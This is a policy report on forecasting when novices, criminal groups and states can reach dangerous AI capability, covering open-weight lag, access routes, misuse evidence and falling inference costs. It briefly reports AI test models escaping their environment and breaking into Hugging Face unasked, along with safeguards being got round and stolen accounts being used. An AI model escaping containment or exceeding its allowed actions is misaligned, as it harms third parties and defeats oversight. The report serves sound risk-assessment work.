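| Assumed lag | Forecast date | Error if R1 caught up (20 January 2025) | Error if the update caught up (28 May 2025) |
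|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 March 2025 | 51 days late | 77 days early |
| 7 months | 12 April 2025 | 82 days late | 46 days early |
| 12 months | 12 September 2025 | 235 days late | 107 days late |
| 16 months | 12 January 2026 | 357 days late | 229 days late |

The one-year lag was too long using either date, though it may have been about right for WeirdML. When R1 came out, a public agency that relied on that lag would have expected to have almost eight more months to prepare.

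### Was R1 a surprise?

R1 can be read as showing the danger of watching only American companies. Until then, the leading open-weight models had mostly come from Meta. Someone who followed Meta would have waited for Llama 4, which SemiAnalysis describes as a setback for open models. OpenAI didn't release gpt-oss-120b until 5 August, 197 days after R1, and at the end of 2025 its ECI score was only slightly higher, at 139.6 compared with 139.3.

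On the other reading, R1 was roughly what a well-informed observer should have expected. Epoch AI pointed out that R1 had the same design as V3, and that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients in public during 2024. It estimated that, excluding salaries and experiments, compute for V3's main training run cost about $5 million and turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million more. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's larger profit margins.

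In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a similar case using the trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also weaker than the leading American models, a difference equivalent to perhaps a factor of two in training cost. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend predicted.

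Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending even $1 million on it produced large gains. He had an interest in playing down R1, because his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reached much the same view of the costs.

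The cost trend explains how DeepSeek could afford R1. Forecasters can't use the trend alone to predict when someone will publish the weights of an o1-level model, because that also depends on which companies are trying to build one and whether they choose to release it openly. A forecaster who accepted all of Amodei's argument but looked only at American developers could still have failed to anticipate R1's release.

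### The American frontier

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A forecast based only on American models would therefore have dated the frontier correctly, since o1 still held the record after R1's release, but it would have given the wrong date for unrestricted access. R1 added little capability for someone who could already pay for o1, but it could be a large step for someone whom OpenAI had banned or who needed a model without outside monitoring.

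The gap between the United States and China differs from the lag between closed and open-weight models. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was available only through a paid interface in September 2025. And in the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model came from Meta, an American company.

The American lead on the ECI has lasted. All eight models that set a record between August 2025 and September 2026 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. According to the State of AI website, the strongest Chinese models were in the top five on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by mid-2026, but none had taken and held first place.

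Some narrower measures are exceptions. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its composite of agentic tests, though its staff still preferred Fable for daily work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 also led a ranking of models that build web pages. A series that includes only American models can therefore understate the composite frontier even when it is right about the best single model overall.

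### Later releases

The seven-month average can be tested on later models. The table below gives each model's lag behind the first closed model to reach the same ECI score. The first row uses Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, and the others use the September 2026 edition.

| Model | Date | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | o3 | 6.7 months |
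| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | about 150 | GPT-5 | about 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

The four models from 2026 trailed by an average of 6.2 months, and each lag was within about two and a half months of the seven-month forecast, so by this measure the later Chinese releases were not very surprising.

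Public reactions were less steady. In January 2026, OpenAI called the race between the two countries "complex and challenging to forecast" and said another "seismic shock" could be coming (The Star, *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China*, 2026). People expected a major DeepSeek release around the Lunar New Year in February, but DeepSeek V4 arrived only in late April and scored below Kimi K2.6 on the ECI.

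Estimates of V4's lag varied widely. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind, the shortest lag of any leading open model in that comparison. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in May put it about eight months behind. A commenter on *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objected that only the US government could run some of CAISI's tests, so outsiders couldn't check whether faults in them had favoured American models. The ECI result for V4 is closer to CAISI's estimate.

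Kimi K3 caused the largest reaction since R1. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. Moonshot AI's own results encouraged this view, with K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Claude Fable 5, which was only 37 days older, on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, so the results were of little use for judging whether K3 had crossed a threshold for misuse.

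scaling01 tried to predict K3's ECI before Epoch AI had a score for it. Converting its Intelligence Index score gave 158.3. The first few benchmark results from Epoch AI and Moonshot AI lowered the estimate to 155.5, and Epoch AI's September edition has 157.3. All three are far below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5 in that edition, so the lag was several months on any of them.

scaling01 also made a forward-looking forecast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated ECI of 161 in April 2026, and the trend for Chinese models reached that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months later. The 90% band ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

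That forecast now looks too late. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and on the Progress Index it matched Claude Fable 5.1, whose ECI was at least 164. If K3.1 Pro's ECI is near that level, a Chinese open-weight model passed 161 about seven months after Mythos Preview. This conclusion applies only to general capability, because Moonshot AI deliberately weakened the model's ability to write attack code.

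GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI was about the same as the average lag for general capability. SemiAnalysis considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 more important in practice than R1. It argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while the two newer models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

### Why the gap hasn't widened

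Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, expected closed models to widen their lead over open ones. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he calls it surprising that they hadn't, given how much more computing power their developers have for training and research. Amodei likewise predicted in January 2025 that the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models would soon end. Almost two years later, Chinese companies were still only months behind on benchmark scores.

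Part of the explanation may be that catching up is easier than leading. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then loses its lead as others work out what it did. It found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before, with 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the first agentic ones. If the time halved again, open models would match the next advance in less than two and a half months. But this pattern rests on only three eras, and SemiAnalysis chose the models and benchmarks for each.

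Benchmarks may also miss part of the gap, partly because Chinese developers train towards well-known tests. Lambert thinks closed models are also more reliable in ways that are hard to measure. According to Tunguz (2026), open and closed models performed similarly on Chatbot Arena for nearly a year after R1, then closed models jumped ahead from GPT-5.2 onwards.

### Computing power

Lambert still expects the gap to grow, and the most obvious reason is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.AI combined. It considers three ways to offset such a difference: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. The first two help well-funded companies too, and Epoch AI doubts that all three together could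 offset a tenfold disadvantage.

American export controls on chips could increase that disadvantage. R1 is only weak evidence that the controls don't work. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei argued that the controls weren't designed to stop a purchase of that size. He expected them to matter once the leading models needed millions of chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may produce better chips of its own.

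Lambert expected Chinese developers of open-weight models to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strength in November therefore doesn't contradict this prediction, and forecasters can test it during 2027.

### Training on closed models' outputs

A developer can train its own model on many answers from a stronger one, a method usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold.

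In experiments with R1, the benefit of training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs depended on the task and on the smaller model's size. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, where R1 scored 97.3%, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9% on the mathematics benchmark but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%.

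If closed developers blocked distillation, or offered their best models only to selected customers, Chinese companies might fall further behind, but this probably wouldn't stop them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Lambert doesn't expect changes in distillation to decide the balance. He adds in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that copying is already getting harder, because the newest agentic skills come from complex practice environments that a model's answers don't reveal.

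When companies hold back closed models, the public frontier rises more slowly, and the measured lag looks shorter than the real difference in technology. scaling01 suspected that, when Kimi K3 came out, American companies had stronger models than the ones they were selling. The shorter lag is the relevant one for misuse by the public.

### Whether companies keep publishing weights

Chinese companies could also keep up technically but stop publishing their weights. Lambert thinks few businesses have a strong financial reason to give away models that cost so much to build. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, but by April 2026 Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases.

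One company's decision to stop releasing open-weight models may not matter much if others continue. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all Chinese developers, have led the open-weight record since July 2025. If each independently had a 30% chance of ending open releases in a given year, the chance that all four would stop would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But a government order or a chip shortage could affect all of them at once, so the real chance is probably higher.

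One company's decision to stop releasing open weights can delay a crossing date. In Epoch AI's September table, Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points more than GLM-5.2, the next best of these open models. At a pace of 15.5 points a year, that difference equals about four months of progress. If Moonshot AI had kept K3 closed, open-weight models would have trailed by that much more until another company released an equally good one. Such a decision cannot undo earlier releases, though, and people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025.

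## What novices, criminal groups and states can reach

Once a company publishes a model's weights, almost anyone can get a copy, but access to a closed model depends on who someone is, where they live and when they ask. So a forecaster estimating a crossing date for a particular kind of misuser has to work out which models that misuser can use.

### Routes to a model

The accessible set A(a,t) can be treated as a filter with stated conditions. A model is in the set if actor a meets every condition on at least one of these routes at date t:

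- A public service. The developer has released the model, and the actor passes any identity and regional checks.
- A hosting company. The weights are public, and at least one company that runs the model for customers accepts the actor.
- The actor's own machines. The actor has a copy of the weights, enough hardware and the technical skill to run the model.
- Special access. The developer lets the actor use a restricted or unreleased model.

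Price can also close any of these routes. An actor who fails a condition for one route can still use the model if another is open. If Z.AI barred a country from its own service, people there could still run GLM-5.2 themselves or find another host. The only legitimate route to Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's approval.

### Estimated delays

An actor's delay is the time since any model, released or not, first reached the level of the best model the actor can use.

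Part of the delay comes from companies holding back new models. They rarely say when a model first worked, so the table below assumes a wait of one to three months, a guess based on two cases. OpenAI discussed the unreleased Astra in August 2026 and released it in September, and about two months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its public release of Claude Fable 5. An actor who can only use open-weight models also waits for them to catch up, which took four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests.

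| Actor | Likely best model | Delay if closed models' safeguards fail | Delay if they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Closed model on a public service, or open-weight model on a hosting service | 1–3 months | 5–10 months |
| Criminal group | Closed model on a public service, or open-weight model on its own machines | 1–3 months | 5–10 months |
| State without a leading developer | As for a criminal group, or a stolen model | 1–3 months, or almost none just after a theft | 5–10 months, or almost none just after a theft |
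| State with a leading developer | Restricted or unreleased model | 0–2 months | 0–2 months |

The last row assumes that the developer cooperates. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that a June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

The delay for open-weight models may now be shorter for general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind public closed models in early December, which would make the total delay four to six months.

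Novices and criminal groups face the same delays in getting access because both can use a publicly released model. They differ more in what they can do with it.

### Novices

Two studies published in 2026 let novices use several leading models, as a real misuser could.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial with 153 participants mentioned earlier. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on practical biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and could switch between models or use several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. The best AI capability available to participants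 rose during the trial, because they could use GPT-5 from the day it came out.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But people with models tended to get further before they stopped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't distinguish modest help from none.

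So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with models to finish, and 12% of those without.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

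The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants weren't getting the most out of the models. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. Some may already have finished their tasks, but the low figure suggests that novices don't always switch to a new model when they can.

For novices, the accessible frontier is better treated as an upper bound on what they can achieve, especially in physical work. They may get closer to that bound as models do more of a task themselves, because the result then depends less on the user's skill.

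Safeguards also affect which model is best for a novice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Some newer closed models are stricter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks SaferAI gave it. A novice with a harmful request may therefore get more from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger closed model, and can use it through a hosting service without owning special hardware.

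### Criminal groups

Threat reports suggest that many criminals use the same commercial models as everyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that criminal and state-sponsored groups continued to use commercial models. Criminals also sell AI services to one another, but these services don't necessarily add to the models that criminals can reach. Google found that one of them, Xanthorox, was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial ones.

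Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, except in one case of distillation.

Anthropic credits the safeguards on its strongest models for the absence of cases, and they may well be part of the explanation. But Claude Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 65 of the 274 days in that period, and investigators need time to find misuse. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals can't or won't use the strongest public models.

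Some tasks don't need a strong model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Android malware that relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

Criminals can also get around identity checks by stealing other people's access. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers used a victim's stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks. A criminal group can therefore reach models that its victims are allowed to use, which could in principle include restricted ones.

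Other groups choose models from companies that are less likely to monitor how their models are used. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Anthropic's and Google's cases show that many hackers still use American models, although the headline of Antipov (2026), *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, claims that hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse.

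Relying on open-weight models puts a group at a much larger disadvantage on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared several Claude models with Chinese open-weight ones. In working out where a photograph was taken, the open-weight Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 km, compared with 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview. In working out where someone lived from their posts, Kimi K3 had an error of 26 km, compared with 20 km for Mythos Preview.

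### States

A state can use everything a criminal group can, and may also have routes that no public record shows.

One way a state can reach the most capable models is through its own country's developers. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the US government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A government that vets a model's first users could presumably use the model too.

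Unreleased models may be stronger still. CSIS notes that the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test. Models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to attack the company. An index built from released models leaves out unreleased ones, so it may understate what a state with access to them can do.

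China's leading developers are some months behind America's on public measures, but the Chinese state may have access to models that these companies haven't released. American politicians are concerned about ties between Chinese developers and the state. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has an annex on Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security in turn named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's infrastructure, though he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China.

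The state-linked hackers that researchers have caught were mostly using publicly available models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing work to AI. Anthropic found that an espionage group linked to Russia had used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations. But a company can see only what passes through its own service, so we can learn little from these cases about what states do with secret models.

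Regional restrictions are a weak barrier to a well-organised actor. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made millions of requests to American models despite these restrictions.

A state could also steal a model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, divides potential thieves into five categories by resources and skill. The lowest three, in ascending order, are amateurs, individual professional hackers, and criminal syndicates and insiders. The top two are routine operations and top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company whose security stops criminals may still lose its weights to a state that makes stealing them a priority.

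A stolen model gives the thief the same freedom as an open-weight model, but its advantage over open-weight models is temporary. If a state stole the strongest model in existence on 1 January, the delays in the table suggest that open-weight models would match it between June and November. The state would then have to steal a newer model to regain its lead.

### When access shrinks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in their software first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the restriction but expected similar abilities to spread before long.

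On 9 June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

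An access rule can separate two groups of people only if the developer can tell them apart. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no way to check the nationality of so many users. Access returned on 1 July.

The US government imposed export controls because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

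The shutdown lowered the best general capability available to the public by only 0.8 ECI points, or about 19 days of progress, because people could still use GPT-5.5 Pro. An organisation that lost access to Mythos 5 may have lost more capability, particularly in cybersecurity. A second shutdown order could have lowered the frontier much further for anyone whose access to GPT-5.5 Pro depended on the same company or government.

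### The open-weight floor

Open-weight models limit how far an actor's frontier can fall. Let O(a,t) be the highest capability among all the open-weight models published by date t that actor a can run. Then

F(a,t) ≥ O(a,t).

O(a,t) can't fall as long as the actor keeps its hardware and its copies of the weights, because nobody can recall a published model. It rises whenever someone publishes a better one.

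On 12 June 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.0. If every closed service had shut down that day, the best publicly available capability would have fallen from 162.5 to 151.0, about nine months of progress, but no further for anyone able to run Kimi K2.6. Four days later, while Anthropic's two models were still unavailable, Z.AI published GLM-5.2, which raised that minimum to 152.0.

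Governments have few ways to slow this rise. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

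China could have more influence over the capability that every misuser can reach, since its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts think Chinese regulation may change soon. New rules could stop that capability from rising.

Novices can lose access to a model more easily than other misusers because they usually depend on a hosting company. If every host dropped a model, a novice without the hardware or skill to run it would lose access, while a criminal group with its own machines would not. A fixed level of capability can also become less dangerous over time. As defenders fix the software vulnerabilities that Kimi K2.6 can exploit, an attacker using it will find fewer targets.

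### How reliable are access lists?

Any list of the models an actor can use is partly guesswork, because each company sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, which discusses Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The firm warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being seen.

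Published cases of misuse aren't a random sample. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found. Investigators sometimes can't tell which model someone used. Google Threat Intelligence Group was highly confident that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software weakness. It didn't think they had used Gemini, but it named no other model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use, though lawful, is also hard to track.

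These gaps matter less for criminals and novices, because the date they gain access to a given level of capability still falls between the release of the first public closed model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. For an ECI of 150, those releases were about eight and a half months apart. That range is wide, but a public agency can prepare for the earlier date.

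A forecaster can also give each model a probability of being accessible. If n models are above the threshold and the actor can use model i with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the actor can use at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

If an actor has a 40% chance of getting access to any one model, its chance of getting access to at least one of four is 87%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The estimate for any single model therefore matters less as more models cross the capability threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because an actor who fails one company's checks is more likely to fail another's.

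The objection is harder to answer for states, because there is no public date for when a state could first have had access to an unreleased or stolen model. A forecaster can only assume some lead over the public frontier and show how the crossing date changes with the size of that lead. At 15.5 ECI points a year, a three-month lead would put a state almost 4 points ahead.

Better evidence could narrow several of these ranges. Developers could publish the exact model and date for each case of misuse, which would show how quickly criminals adopt new models. They could also disclose when an unreleased model first reached a given score, so forecasters wouldn't have to guess how long companies hold models back. Public confirmation of weight thefts would be even more informative, though companies and governments may have reasons to keep them secret.

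Trials could measure the effect of access to models. CSIS recommends that the US government develop tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Researchers could extend these tests by giving one group only open-weight models and another group closed models as well.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that AI developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern help for people with little skill. They generally don't discuss highly skilled and well-funded attackers, who may gain less from AI at first but could do the most damage. The Forum advises companies to state their assumptions about each attacker's tools, skills and resources. If forecasters also stated their assumptions about each actor's access, others could correct a specific assumption when new evidence appeared and recalculate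 the crossing date.

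## What a fixed budget can buy

Someone who passes every access check may still not be able to afford everything a model can do. Difficult tasks can take many attempts and millions of tokens, and the user usually pays for each token. The budget-limited frontier is the highest capability an actor can obtain without spending more than a stated sum. If s(m,B) is the best result that model m can produce for at most B dollars, then the budget-limited frontier for actor a at date t is

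F(a,t,B) = max s(m,B) over all m in A(a,t).

With a large enough budget, this is the same as the ordinary accessible frontier.

METR (2026) explains that researchers can either fix spending and compare models' scores, or fix the score and compare how much each model costs to reach it. The first method gives the budget-limited frontier, and the second gives the price of a capability, which a forecaster can follow over time.

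### The cost of a success

The price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs, because models use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the expected cost of a success is

(price per token × tokens per attempt) / chance of success per attempt.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per success. In an invented example, a model called Oak costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each attempt costs $20, so a success costs $25 on average. A second model, Willow, costs $1 per million tokens but uses 6 million per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. Each attempt costs $6, so a success costs $30 on average.

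Which model is better also depends on how many attempts the user can pay for.

| Budget | Chance of success with Oak | Chance of success with Willow |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 0% (no attempts) | 36% (2 attempts) |
| $20 | 80% (1 attempt) | 49% (3 attempts) |
| $60 | 99% (3 attempts) | 89% (10 attempts) |

With $26, the best plan is to try each model once, which succeeds 84% of the time.

METR adds that spending should ideally include every cost, such as running experiments. For a misuser who needs laboratory materials, tokens may be a small part of the total. A criminal using a victim's account pays nothing for tokens, so a budget limit calculated from token prices doesn't apply.

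### When a task becomes affordable

Suppose that a task costs C dollars today and that the cost of the same result falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs C/kᵗ, so it comes within a budget of B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model can do so only for $50,000. Someone with $500 has to wait for the cost to fall a hundredfold. If costs fall tenfold a year, this takes

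ln(100) / ln(10) = 2 years.

If they fall fivefold a year, it takes 2.9 years. Someone with $5,000 has to wait only half as long in either case.

Small differences in budget therefore don't matter much. When costs fall tenfold a year, having half as much money delays an actor by less than four months. An error in k can matter far more. The formula applies only once some model can do the task, because before then no budget is large enough.

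### How fast prices have fallen

In a 2025 analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched an older model's score. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi-4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch AI estimated that the price of GPT-4's performance on this test had fallen 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and score levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

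These figures cover only the price per token, but newer models often use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The fall was much faster for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, it was 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, the data were too sparse to establish that the cost fell.

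Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the figure for algorithms is based on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

A task can become cheaper even when tokens become more expensive. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

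In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a faster decline in its newest estimate, with the price of AI falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) explains that this figure comes from measuring the cost of completing tasks since 2023 with different models, effort settings and token limits.

Zhu's own estimate is far slower. Based on posted prices from 86 providers, Zhu estimates that the average price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

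The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for the person with $500.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
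| Zhu | Average price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study averages. Zhu includes every benchmarked model on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that is good enough, which is the one a misuser with little money would look for. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price per token fell by 37% a year for a middling level and 57% a year for a higher one, still much more slowly than the other studies found.

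Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But the data for that question covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest at some level of performance, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. A forecaster of misuse should probably start by assuming that prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year, because those estimates count tokens and follow the cheapest adequate models.

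Prices also fall in steps. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. A dangerous task may therefore remain too expensive for months, then become affordable on the day a cheap model comes out.

One such model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was priced at a fifth of GPT-5.5, a flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two models, and which one did better depended on the task. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks with results for both, but on a test of finding information in very long texts, it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

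A falling average price can be misleading for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reports data from the spending platform Ramp showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The leading models' share of these businesses' usage also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the saving probably came from using weaker models.

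### What AISI's cyber tests cost

AISI published costs alongside the July 2026 tests in which open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The table shows the cost of a 100-million-token run on AISI's 32-step simulated network.

| Model | Cost per run | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | Furthest of the four |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
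| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | Level with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5's result for a little over half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, but it also achieved less, so that price difference doesn't show how much cheaper the same capability had become.

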